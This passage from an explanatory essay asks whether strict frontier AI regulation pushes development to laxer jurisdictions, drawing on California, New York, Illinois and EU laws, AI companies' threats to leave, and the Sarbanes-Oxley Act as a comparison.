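# Would strict regulation of frontier AI push development to laxer jurisdictions?

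## What would it mean for AI development to move abroad?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, often called labs, build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A lab needs researchers, investors, customers and computing power (compute), which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Governments in Europe and the United States have argued for several years over how tightly to regulate this work, because a model that helps a chemist or programmer may also help someone make a weapon or attack a power grid.

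Opponents of strict rules argue that if one jurisdiction makes frontier AI development difficult, labs will move it to another. The strict jurisdiction would then lose the industry, and the danger its lawmakers worried about would continue where their rules do not apply.

Some supporters of regulation acknowledge that it could push development abroad. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early case for safety standards, government oversight and possibly licences. Their open problems include regulatory flight, where a firm moves an activity to another jurisdiction to escape a rule. They accept that a safety regime "could prove counterproductive" if it had that effect. To avoid this, they suggest regulating the models that people in a country can use, since hardly anyone would emigrate to get a different chatbot and companies want to keep their customers.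 Whether that works depends on what would move abroad.

### Six things that could happen

1. A lab moves its headquarters or legal seat. Tesla did the second of these in 2024, when it switched its incorporation from Delaware to Texas after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package. Its factories stayed where they were.
2. A lab moves its training compute. Imagine one that keeps its San Francisco offices but trains its next model in a data centre in the Gulf. The finished model is a set of numbers, and engineers can copy it home.
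3. A lab moves its staff. The same company might send the team that designs its training runs to London and leave the chips in Texas, since researchers reach them over a network anyway.
4. New investment goes elsewhere, though nothing already built leaves. Governments can cause this as well as companies. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends limiting some federal AI funding to states with burdensome AI rules, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A strict state could lose a research centre that it never had.
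5. A lab withdraws a product from a market. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive (an order limiting what may go to foreigners) that cut off non-US citizens from Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. The government forced this withdrawal, but it shows how a product can disappear from a market while its maker stays put.
6. Rivals elsewhere gain ground and nobody moves. Economists call this leakage: an activity shrinks in one place and grows in another, whether or not any firm relocates. The White House acted on a fear of this kind in May 2026, when it postponed an order on government review of new models over worries about American competitiveness. The final version cut the review window from 90 days to 30, as the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* recounts. Those 60 days would have been a gift to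 any foreign competitor that faced no review.

The simple argument treats these as the same, but they do very different damage. When a company moves its legal seat, the old jurisdiction loses some fees and perhaps some authority over the company. If the researchers leave, it loses the industry itself. Withdrawing a product hurts local customers, but the jobs stay and the government keeps its authority over the lab. With leakage, a government can keep every lab it had and still find that the most dangerous models now come from companies it cannot regulate.

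A move abroad is also only regulatory flight if the motive is to escape regulation. From outside, a lab that builds a data centre abroad to escape a safety rule looks much like one that builds there for cheap electricity. Anyone counting departures after a new law has to estimate how many would have happened without it, and companies' own explanations are not fully reliable because companies have reasons to blame the law.

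### Rules about places and rules about customers

How easily a lab can escape a rule by moving depends on what triggers the rule. A location-based rule applies to what people do in a particular place. For example, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for lab staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), explains that California's protection for whistleblowers at AI labs covers employees based in the state. If a lab moved its risk team to Nevada, those employees would lose that protection.

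A market-based rule applies to anyone who offers a product in a territory, wherever they made it. Under the EU's AI Act, a lab that deploys a model in the EU has safety duties if training the model took at least 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), a limit known as a compute threshold. The duties apply whether the lab trained the model in Texas or in Finland. To avoid them, a lab has to give up its European customers or ask the EU's AI Office for a waiver.

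This mostly works for products that labs sell, but a lab can also use a model inside the company without releasing it, which is known as internal deployment. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a licence to release a model might not be enough, and that governments might need to license development too. They noted that thieves can steal a model before release, staff may already be using it, and some labs may plan to sell only the things they invent with it. A development licence would cover more of what a lab does, but it would most naturally apply by location, so a lab that can move could escape it more easily than a licence to release.

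Real laws often mix the two types. The consultancy KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) lists all three American state laws on frontier AI as covering models that a lab develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* finds no such limit in California's law.

### What counts as strict

"Strict" regulation can mean many things. At the mild end, a government asks labs to publish how they manage risk and to report accidents. Under California's law, a lab writes its own safety framework, and the state can fine it for breaking its own promises. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting that law into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe this approach as trusting companies to design their safety practices while giving government the means to check their claims. Its weakness is that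 a lab can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. ARI, an advocacy group that wants tougher rules, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years.

A government can go further and make labs hire outside auditors. It can also write the safety standards itself and give an agency the power to fine violators or bar them from the market.

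The next option is mandatory testing with the power to block a release. Anderljung and colleagues compare this to the rules for medicines, which companies can sell only after proper testing. Congress has begun to consider it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a September draft that would also put a duty of care on AI firms. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework with a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Neither the draft nor the framework is law.

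The strictest proposals would have a government cap training or stop it. The 2023 proposal includes one such cap among possible future safety standards, which would limit any new model to some multiple of the compute used for the largest model already known to be safe. If that model used 10^26 operations and the multiple were three, the ceiling would be 3 × 10^26. Other proposals would pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces their successors, or prohibit "superintelligence" outright. Lorica (2026), who admits to being cautious about new regulation, asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* whether a lab that uses a coding agent to improve its training software would already be breaking such a ban. Supporters need to answer that question before anyone can enforce a pause.

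A lab's incentive to leave depends on what a regulation requires. Disclosure takes some staff time and causes some embarrassment. A blocked release deprives the lab of income from a model it has already paid to build, and a halt takes away its business.

### The rules in December 2026

Four laws matter most, and two of them do not bind anyone yet.

| Law | Takes effect | Models covered | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Outside checks | Details from |
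|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Over 10^26 operations | 15 days | Optional; labs disclose their approach | KPMG |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Over 10^26 operations | 72 hours | Optional; labs disclose their approach | KPMG |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | 1 January 2027 | Over 10^26 operations | 72 hours | Yearly audit from 2028 | KPMG |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | August 2025; enforcement due from August 2026 | At least 10^25 operations, deployed in the EU | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Independent evaluators for most new frontier models | Kodama and Chen |

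All three state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident puts lives at imminent risk. Their heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to labs with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois is the only American jurisdiction that requires an independent safety audit, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026).

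The European duties are heavier. Every provider of a general-purpose model must produce technical documentation and paperwork on copyright and training data. For the most powerful models, the Code of Practice adds duties on risk management, security and evaluation, and recommends that evaluators get at least twenty working days with a model before release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code. Meta declined and has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

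No federal statute in the United States regulates the development of frontier models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites labs to voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government security review before release. The order states that it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*). Under separate agreements, a federal testing centre can evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

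The government acted more strictly that month than its order suggested. Ten days after the order, it issued the directive on Mythos and Fable, and it also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. That seems about right, except that a licensing scheme normally has published criteria that labs can plan around.

Congress may replace the state laws. A House discussion draft would require transparency and incident reporting and, for three years, bar state laws that specifically regulate model development, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws.

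### Why these rules are a weak test

Most of the rules now on the books are mild. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, compared the three state laws in October 2026. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) treats mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. AEI would be unlikely to approve of a law that it expected to drive the labs out of California. The fines are also small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company that qualifies as a large developer.

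These laws are mild because stricter bills failed or lost their strict provisions before passing. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have put obligations on compute providers and auditors as well as developers and required labs to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after heavy opposition from industry, including warnings that it would drive AI work out of the state. Lawmakers later dropped mandatory outside evaluation from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. CSIS observes that the remaining requirements mirror what the industry already does.

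If no lab leaves California over SB 53, that is only slight evidence against the claim that strict regulation drives AI development elsewhere, because a lab would save little by leaving and the law has been in force for less than a year. A departure would be stronger evidence for the claim, if the lab left because of the law.

The EU comes closer to a real test, since its duties cost more and its fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. But its rules apply to labs that serve European customers, wherever those labs are based. The EU's experience can therefore show whether labs will withhold products from Europeans, but it is much weaker evidence on whether a lab would move its researchers or chips to escape a rule on training. No government has yet imposed such a rule on a leading lab, so the evidence has to come from other industries. The best-measured case is the Sarbanes-Oxley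 Act of 2002, a US law on financial reporting that critics also expected to drive companies and capital abroad.

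## What have AI companies threatened, and what did they then do?

Most warnings that regulation will drive AI companies away come from the companies it would affect, or from their investors. The most detailed is a letter from Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, to Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's SB 1047. The firm feared "another government decision that pushes tech companies out of California".

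Andreessen Horowitz thought SB 1047 would probably lead developers to build their models outside California, at a time when Chinese companies were catching up. It reasoned that most software rules apply once a company offers a product to customers, but SB 1047 would have applied to a developer even if it never sold its model. The bill's shutdown requirement would have applied before training began. Breaking the rules could have cost a developer 10 per cent of the price of its training compute the first time and 30 per cent after that, so $10 million and then $30 million for a model trained on $100 million of compute. The developer's officers would also have had to sign risk assessments under penalty of perjury.

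The point about training is sound, because a lab might escape a duty on training by moving. But Wiener replied that the bill would cover any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based.

The firm's examples of companies that had already turned away from California are weaker. Apple announced a new campus in North Carolina in 2021 but had not built it by 2024, and it kept its headquarters in California. Hewlett Packard Enterprise moved to Houston to cut costs and recruit staff. Tesla is the strongest example, because Elon Musk threatened in 2020 to move its headquarters over pandemic restrictions and moved it from Palo Alto to Austin the next year. But Tesla kept its car factory in Fremont, and in 2023 it opened an engineering headquarters in Palo Alto.

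### OpenAI and the EU, 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Congress for an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could take licences away. Eight days later, in London, he said that OpenAI might leave the EU over its draft AI Act. *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) quotes him as saying, "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating." He worried that the draft might classify models such as GPT-4 as "high risk", which would bring extra safety requirements, and he thought OpenAI might be technically unable to meet some of them.

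If he had gone through with it, Europeans would have lost ChatGPT, but no researchers or chips would have moved, because OpenAI developed its models in the United States.

OpenAI's threat to quit Europe lasted two days. During that time Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, said that the protection of citizens "cannot be bargained". On 26 May 2023 Altman tweeted that OpenAI had "no plans to leave" (DW, *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*, 2023).

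The draft was already moving in OpenAI's direction, however. Altman had told Reuters that he'd heard it was "going to get pulled back". The final Act puts general-purpose models in their own category, with duties on documentation and risk management that now apply, rather than treating them as high-risk by default. OpenAI had argued for something like this before Altman's London visit, and France, Germany and Italy pressed for lighter rules on these models later in 2023. It is hard to credit the change to one remark that Altman took back within the week.

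OpenAI announced an office in Dublin that September. By August 2025 it was seeking credit for following European rules. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), asked California to treat a lab as compliant with state rules if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice, as OpenAI intended to do, or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. He also warned against a liability regime that would push startups out of the state.

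### The fight over SB 1047

The big labs' letters about SB 1047 were less threatening than the campaign around them. Meta wrote to Wiener in June 2024 to complain that the bill required safety tests for which no benchmarks existed and put unrealistic obligations on companies that release their models openly. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* mentions no threat to leave.

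OpenAI (2024) went further, telling Wiener in an August letter that the bill would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". It did not say that OpenAI would leave too, or where the engineers and entrepreneurs would go. It also quoted a warning from Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from San Jose, that companies might incorporate elsewhere or decline to release models in California. Companies could do both without moving any research jobs. In most of the letter, OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI instead, but a federal rule would still apply to engineers who moved to another state. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of his bill, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*.

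The closest thing to a study of the question was *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills*, a six-page analysis by the economics firm Encina Advisors, dated 12 August 2024. Encina concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI industry would close or move out of state. It did not state who had commissioned the work. The California Foundation for Commerce and Education published the analysis. The foundation is a research group affiliated with the California Chamber of Commerce, which led the business coalition against the bill and promoted the findings in *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes*.

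Encina reached its conclusion without a model of how companies choose where to operate. It first showed how much California had to lose, including 32 of the 50 most promising private AI companies and over half of the world's investment in AI startups in 2023. It then argued that the bill would create uncertainty, because startups couldn't be sure that they would stay under the $100 million threshold and large labs couldn't promise that nobody would get around their safeguards. Its argument about startups relied on a question-and-answer piece by Andreessen Horowitz, another opponent of the bill.

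Encina gave no evidence that uncertainty would lead companies to leave. It did not estimate what compliance or a move would cost, or how many companies would go. It had produced estimates for earlier bills that the Chamber opposed. For example, it estimated that a bill on overtime pay after 32 hours a week would eliminate between 340,600 and 1.02 million jobs, according to CalChamber's *Economic Impact Study Estimates Job Losses*. But for SB 1047, it said the industry was too young for easy estimates.

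Its figures for the tax at stake are not much help either. The $1.86 billion of state income tax comes from everyone who works in research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences, outside biotechnology and nanotechnology. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for a small fraction of those 111,259 people and 3,496 workplaces. Encina also described a rise in capital gains tax from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as 32 per cent, when it is 132 per cent, and the Chamber repeated the mistake.

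Encina does seem right that companies leaving California would prefer other American states, because these already had clusters of AI firms and moving there would cost less than going overseas. If so, even a correct forecast about SB 1047 would be weak evidence about whether companies would leave the United States.

Lawmakers softened the bill in mid-August, partly at Anthropic's suggestion. They removed the perjury penalties and a proposed new state agency, both of which Andreessen Horowitz had attacked. OpenAI sent its letter of opposition about a week later. Musk, who had actually moved a headquarters out of California, said the state should probably pass the bill.

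Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message, Newsom (2024) wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he did not mention the possibility that any of them would leave. He objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and computing power rather than their actual risk, so it would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He also wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". Opponents had spent the summer warning him that companies would leave, so this may have been an unstated reason for the veto.

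### Britain's copyright rules

OpenAI made a similar forecast in Britain in 2025, about copyright rather than safety. The government proposed to let AI developers copy published works for training unless the owners opted out, while OpenAI wanted an exception with no opt-out. OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) predicted that under the government's plan investment would go to friendlier places and AI researchers would "likely flow from the UK into other countries". OpenAI also said that it would find it difficult to expand its small research staff in Britain.

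As proof, OpenAI pointed to Stargate, its newly announced plan to spend $500 billion on data centres in the United States. It said exceptions in American copyright law, such as fair use, made the plan possible. It is doubtful that these exceptions were a main reason. American courts had not yet settled whether fair use covers AI training, and OpenAI was defending itself against the New York Times on that question. Most of OpenAI's staff and investors were also in the United States.

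At first the company did the opposite of what it had predicted. In September 2025, while the copyright question was still open, it announced Stargate UK with the chipmaker Nvidia and the data centre company Nscale. They planned to install 8,000 GPUs, the chips that labs use to train and run models, in north-east England, with room to grow to 31,000.

OpenAI paused its Stargate UK data center project in April 2026. It said it would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) reports that the regulation mainly concerned copyright.

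Of these cases, this comes closest to a warning that came true, but the cause is unclear. Bloomberg noted that OpenAI was cutting back its spending plans before a public listing. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* suggested that wider uncertainties might lie behind the decision. British industrial electricity is expensive whatever Parliament does about copyright. If regulation did play a part, it delayed new investment in a country that had no law on frontier AI safety.

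### OpenAI's restructuring in California

The most direct threat to leave an American state concerned OpenAI's corporate structure and had little to do with AI safety. In 2025 OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, wanted to reorganise so that investors could hold shares in its business, and a $19 billion funding deal depended on the change. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing the plan and could have sued or set conditions. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. A spokesperson said there were no concrete plans to move.

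Within about two months, Altman had assured Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, that OpenAI would stay in the state and expand there, according to Asianet Newsable's account of a later Journal report. On 27 October the two sides signed a memorandum (California Attorney General, 2025). OpenAI agreed to keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the business in California, and Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring.

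OpenAI's promise to stay in California is loose. It is subject to the directors' duties under Delaware law, so the board could probably move the company if it decided those duties required it. OpenAI must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before relocating either headquarters, but the memorandum does not restrict where it puts its researchers or training compute. Critics quoted in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) found the agreement as a whole full of holes.

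It is also unclear what leaving would have achieved. OpenAI's nonprofit was already a Delaware corporation, and the attorney general claims authority over out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California, so moving alone might not have ended his review. The preamble to the memorandum OpenAI signed attributes the company's growth "in large part" to having its home in California, with access to the talent there. Preambles are written to be polite, but access to talent is a plausible reason why OpenAI stayed.

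### Products withheld from Europe

Companies have more often followed through on threats to hold back products. In June 2024 Apple said it would delay several features in the EU, including its Apple Intelligence tools. In July Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to the European market. Andreessen Horowitz cited both cases as evidence that developers might leave California or stop offering products there.

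These cases support only the second possibility. Apple and Meta changed what they offered in Europe but did not move their development. Meta kept its AI research lab in Paris even during the period when its licence barred French companies from using some of its newest models.

Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that requires the largest platforms to open up to rivals. Meta complained of an unpredictable regulatory environment, and its main dispute at the time was with privacy regulators over training AI on Europeans' posts. Neither company cited AI safety rules as its reason, and both announcements came before the AI Act entered into force in August 2024.

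Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones in April 2025, but later that year Apple was still withholding iPhone Mirroring, another of the delayed features. Meta did as it had said and excluded people and companies based in the EU from the licence for the multimodal models it released in September 2024. A company can reverse either decision with a software update or a new licence, so both are much cheaper than relocating a research team.

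### Since the state laws passed

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on frontier AI. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. According to California State Senate material, Newsom asked the group for an "empirical, science-based" analysis, which he had found missing from the bill. Wiener drew on the group's report for SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

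Lawmakers weakened SB 53 as well before it passed. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. They also dropped a duty to publish risk assessments of models that a lab uses only internally. Labs instead send the state confidential summaries. Anthropic supported the bill, while two technology trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

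No lab covered by SB 53 appears to have moved its headquarters or its training out of California because of the law. The closest case is xAI, Musk's AI company, which gained a Texas parent company when SpaceX bought it in February 2026. But SpaceX had announced its move from California in July 2024, more than a year before SB 53, and Musk blamed that move on a state law about gender identity in schools.

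Labs do train models in other states, but that began earlier too. xAI built its main data centre in Memphis in 2024, and OpenAI chose Abilene, Texas, for the first Stargate site. Cheap land and available power are enough to explain these choices. SB 53's coverage doesn't depend on where the chips are, so training in Texas doesn't exempt a lab.

New York's and Illinois's laws are not yet in force, so they could not have driven any companies out. No leading lab has its headquarters in either state.

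In June 2026, after the federal interventions over Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6, the AI industry was asking for formal regulation. It had donated heavily to Donald Trump in the hope of being left alone, but *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that executives at frontier labs considered this ad hoc oversight more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed.

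Austria saw an opening in this and tried to attract American labs by offering legal stability. The AI Act applies in Austria as it does in the rest of the EU, but a lab that already sells to Europeans would take on few new duties by moving to Vienna, and if the US government let it leave, it might escape orders that arrive without warning. No leading lab seems to have accepted. Still, the offer is a reminder that companies can dislike unpredictable government more than strict government, so the jurisdiction with laxer rules on paper may not be the more attractive one.

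### Bluffs or successful bargaining?

Only two of the threats concerned a lab's own departure, Altman's remark in 2023 and the discussions that the Journal reported in 2025, and OpenAI disowned both. The rest were not bluffs but forecasts about what others would do, such as startups, engineers and "developers". Such forecasts are easy to make, and hardly anyone checks them later.

But a threat that works never has to be carried out. If a lab really would leave over a rule that cost it $1 billion a year, but lawmakers who heard this always stopped at $100 million, the lab would stay. It would also stay if no rule, however expensive, could make it leave. The record so far is consistent with both possibilities, because the rules that companies complained about most were changed or vetoed before they could have much effect.

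It is unclear how much of that softening the threats caused. Lawmakers also heard many other objections, some of them good. Meta's complaint about missing benchmarks would have been a reason to amend SB 1047 even if every lab in California had promised to stay. Anthropic won changes to the same bill by proposing amendments. The threats probably had a small effect, particularly in a state that is proud to host the industry, but Newsom's stated reasons don't show it.

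In the EU, by contrast, duties on frontier models took effect. The labs that signed the Code of Practice stayed in the market, and so did Meta, which refused to sign. Duties of that weight have therefore not driven the leading labs out of a large market, although labs might respond differently to a rule on training.

For now, lawmakers told that a lab will relocate should ask what the move would cost and whether the lab has taken any steps towards it. A threat to withhold a product is more credible, since Apple and Meta have both withheld products.

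## What did the Sarbanes-Oxley Act require, and what did it cost?

In December 2001 Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, went bankrupt after hiding debts from investors. The following June the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary expenses as investments, which made it look profitable. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had approved both companies' accounts.

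Auditors had little reason to challenge their clients. Many also sold them consulting, and *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of more than 120 studies, reports that such extra services accounted for about half of what audit clients paid them in 2002. Oversight consisted of state licences and self-regulation that hardly anyone enforced.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) almost unanimously in July 2002. It required each public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that the company's filings contained no material misstatements. It also barred audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audited. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set auditing standards, inspect audit firms and punish violators. The PCAOB is a private nonprofit overseen by the US Securities and Exchange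 Commission (SEC).

Most arguments since then have been about Section 404, which covers a company's controls over its financial reporting. A control can be as simple as requiring two signatures on a large payment. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess these controls in each annual report, and 404(b) requires an outside auditor to test them and publish its own opinion.

Section 404 does not specify which controls a company should have. A 1977 law already required public companies to have reasonable ones, and a company can report that its controls are weak and leave them that way. Coates and Srinivasan cite a study of 733 companies that reported a serious weakness in the three years to 2006. Three years later, 30 per cent were still reporting the same weakness. SOX therefore works mainly through disclosure, like California's SB 53, but it requires an outside check for larger companies.

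### Who had to comply

SOX covers companies that register their shares with the SEC, including foreign companies that list in the United States. It is a market-based rule, so an American company would still be covered if it moved its headquarters to London but kept selling shares to the American public. To avoid SOX, it would have to leave the American stock market, and even then SOX might apply if it had sold bonds to the public. Until the SEC relaxed its rules in 2007, a foreign company that gave up its American listing generally had to stay registered, and so keep complying with SOX, unless it had fewer than 300 shareholders living in the United States.

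The SEC introduced Section 404 in stages, starting in 2004 with American companies that had a public float (the value of the shares held by outside investors) of at least $75 million. Foreign companies followed about two years later. The SEC repeatedly extended the deadline for smaller American companies to provide the auditor's report, until Congress permanently exempted them from it in 2010. Congress also exempted many newly public companies for up to five years in 2012, and the SEC exempted more companies with low revenue in 2020.

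All public companies still have to assess their own controls. The table shows which ones also needed an auditor's report in June 2025, according to *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress.

| Company | Auditor's report on controls required? |
|---|---|
| Float under $75 million | No |
| Float of $75 million to $700 million, revenue under $100 million | No |
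| Float of $75 million to $700 million, revenue of $100 million or more | Yes |
| Float of $700 million or more | Yes |
| Newly public, revenue under $1.235 billion | No, for up to five years |

These exemptions now cover about half of public companies. *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (Cunningham 2025) cites a count of 3,142 auditors' reports and 6,205 managers' assessments for 2020.

### What companies paid

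Before Section 404 took effect, the SEC estimated that 404(a) would cost each company $91,000. It said it did not have enough information to estimate what auditors would charge under 404(b). The consultancy Charles River Associates then found that companies in the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, had spent an average of $5.9 million on Section 404 in the first year.

Critics emphasized the difference. In 2007 Hal Scott, director of the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, which wanted lighter rules, told Congress that the SEC's estimate was off by a factor of 48. As Coates and Srinivasan point out, the comparison was unfair because the SEC's figure left out the cost of auditors. The SEC's figure was also for the average company, while Charles River had surveyed the largest companies.

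The SEC's estimate was probably still much too low. GAO found that auditors accounted for almost half of Section 404 costs in a later survey. If that was also true in the first year, the large companies spent about $3 million each on their own work, more than thirty times what the SEC had expected the average company to spend.

Surveys give only a rough estimate of the cost because they depend on managers' guesses about how much time they spent on SOX. They also can't show how much audit fees would have risen anyway after Enron. *The effect of SOX section 404* (Iliev, 2010) addresses this problem with a method called regression discontinuity, which here compares companies just above and below the $75 million float threshold. A company with a float of $76 million had to comply in 2004, while an otherwise similar one with $74 million did not. If audit fees jump at the threshold, SOX is the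 likely reason.

Iliev found that complying with SOX raised audit fees by 86 per cent. For the average company in the comparison, worth about $135 million, the increase was about $528,000, or 0.4 per cent of its market value, in one year. Small companies' share prices rose when the SEC extended their deadline to comply, and Iliev concluded that SOX reduced their value on balance. These results do not carry over to large companies, which were far above the size cutoff used in the comparison.

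Surveys showed that costs had fallen by 15 to 40 per cent by the second year, partly because companies and auditors had learned how to do the work. In 2007, after companies complained, the PCAOB replaced its first auditing standard with a looser one. Auditors could now concentrate on the riskiest controls, rely more on work that others had done and skip some of the most elaborate tests. Companies reported further savings of about 25 per cent. By 2012, companies worth less than $10 billion were paying an average of $350,000 for the auditor's report on controls, roughly 30 per cent of their audit bill.

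SOX has always taken a larger share of small companies' resources, because much of the work is the same whatever the size of the business. In the surveys that Cunningham cites, companies with floats under $1 billion spend about $1 million a year on compliance, and those with floats over $10 billion spend about $2 million. That would be 0.2 per cent of a $500 million float but 0.01 per cent of a $20 billion float. If SOX drove companies out of the American market, the small ones should have left first.

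Some companies kept themselves small to avoid Section 404. The accounting scholar Allen (2025), in *Testimony of Abigail M. Allen, on Behalf of Coauthors*, cites an estimate by Ewens, Xiao and Xu, who studied how companies keep their public floats just below the regulatory thresholds. They inferred that companies near the $75 million threshold saw the net cost of crossing it as 1.8 per cent of their market value, or $1.35 million for a company worth $75 million.

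### What the critics predicted

Critics expected SOX to do damage well beyond the cost of compliance. In 2003, William Donaldson, then chair of the SEC, predicted that it would lead to a "loss of risk-taking zeal". The law professors Henry Butler and Larry Ribstein called it a "litigation time bomb". Shareholder lawsuits increased until 2004 but soon fell back to their earlier level.

The most common prediction about location was that companies would list their shares abroad. John Thain and Robert Greifeld, the heads of the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq, warned that SOX was discouraging foreign companies from listing in the US. Scott's committee made a similar case in 2006 and asked the SEC and PCAOB to relax Section 404. In January 2007 the consultancy McKinsey warned, in a report for Senator Charles Schumer and New York's then mayor, Michael Bloomberg, that the city could lose its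 lead in finance to London.

Like the companies that opposed SB 1047, these critics had something to lose. Exchanges earn fees from listings, and Bloomberg and Schumer represented the city where many of the jobs were. McKinsey also blamed American visa rules and the risk of lawsuits for New York's problems, so even a correct forecast would not have shown that SOX was the cause.

The largest estimate of the law's cost comes from the accounting researcher Ivy Zhang. In *Economic consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2007), she put the loss in the value of American shares at $1.4 trillion. Zhang looked at share prices around the main events that led to the law, and used the returns of foreign companies that did not trade in the United States to estimate how American shares would normally have moved on those days. American shares did significantly worse than this estimate. If the law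 caused the difference, investors expected it to cost companies far more than it would benefit them.

The main objection, from Leuz (2007) in *Was the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 really this costly?*, is that bad news unrelated to SOX came out on several of Zhang's dates, so the law may not explain the losses. Comparing American shares with foreign ones removes the effect of news that affects the whole world equally, but not of news that is worse for American companies, and there was plenty of that in the summer of 2002.

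The size of the estimate is another reason for doubt. The United States had about 6,500 public companies when SOX passed. Even if each had paid $5.9 million every year, as the largest did in the first year, their combined spending would have taken 36 years to reach $1.4 trillion. Most of the loss would have to come from indirect costs, such as executives taking fewer risks, or from something other than SOX.

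Other researchers used similar methods and reached the opposite conclusion. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley act of 2002 and capital-market behavior* (2006), Jain and Rezaee found that share prices rose on days when the law became more likely to pass. In *A Lobbying Approach to Evaluating the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2007), Hochberg, Sapienza and Vissing-Jorgensen found that, in the months before SOX passed, shares of companies whose executives had lobbied against strict rules returned about 10 percentage points more than shares of other companies. Investors apparently expected to benefit more from the law at those companies.

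None of these studies can settle what SOX cost in the end. Investors in 2002 could not have known that the PCAOB would loosen its standard five years later or that Congress would exempt the smallest companies from the auditor's report.

### The costs two decades later

At a June 2025 House subcommittee hearing on what SOX costs today, three of the four witnesses mainly criticised Section 404(b) (Ho, 2025, *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*).

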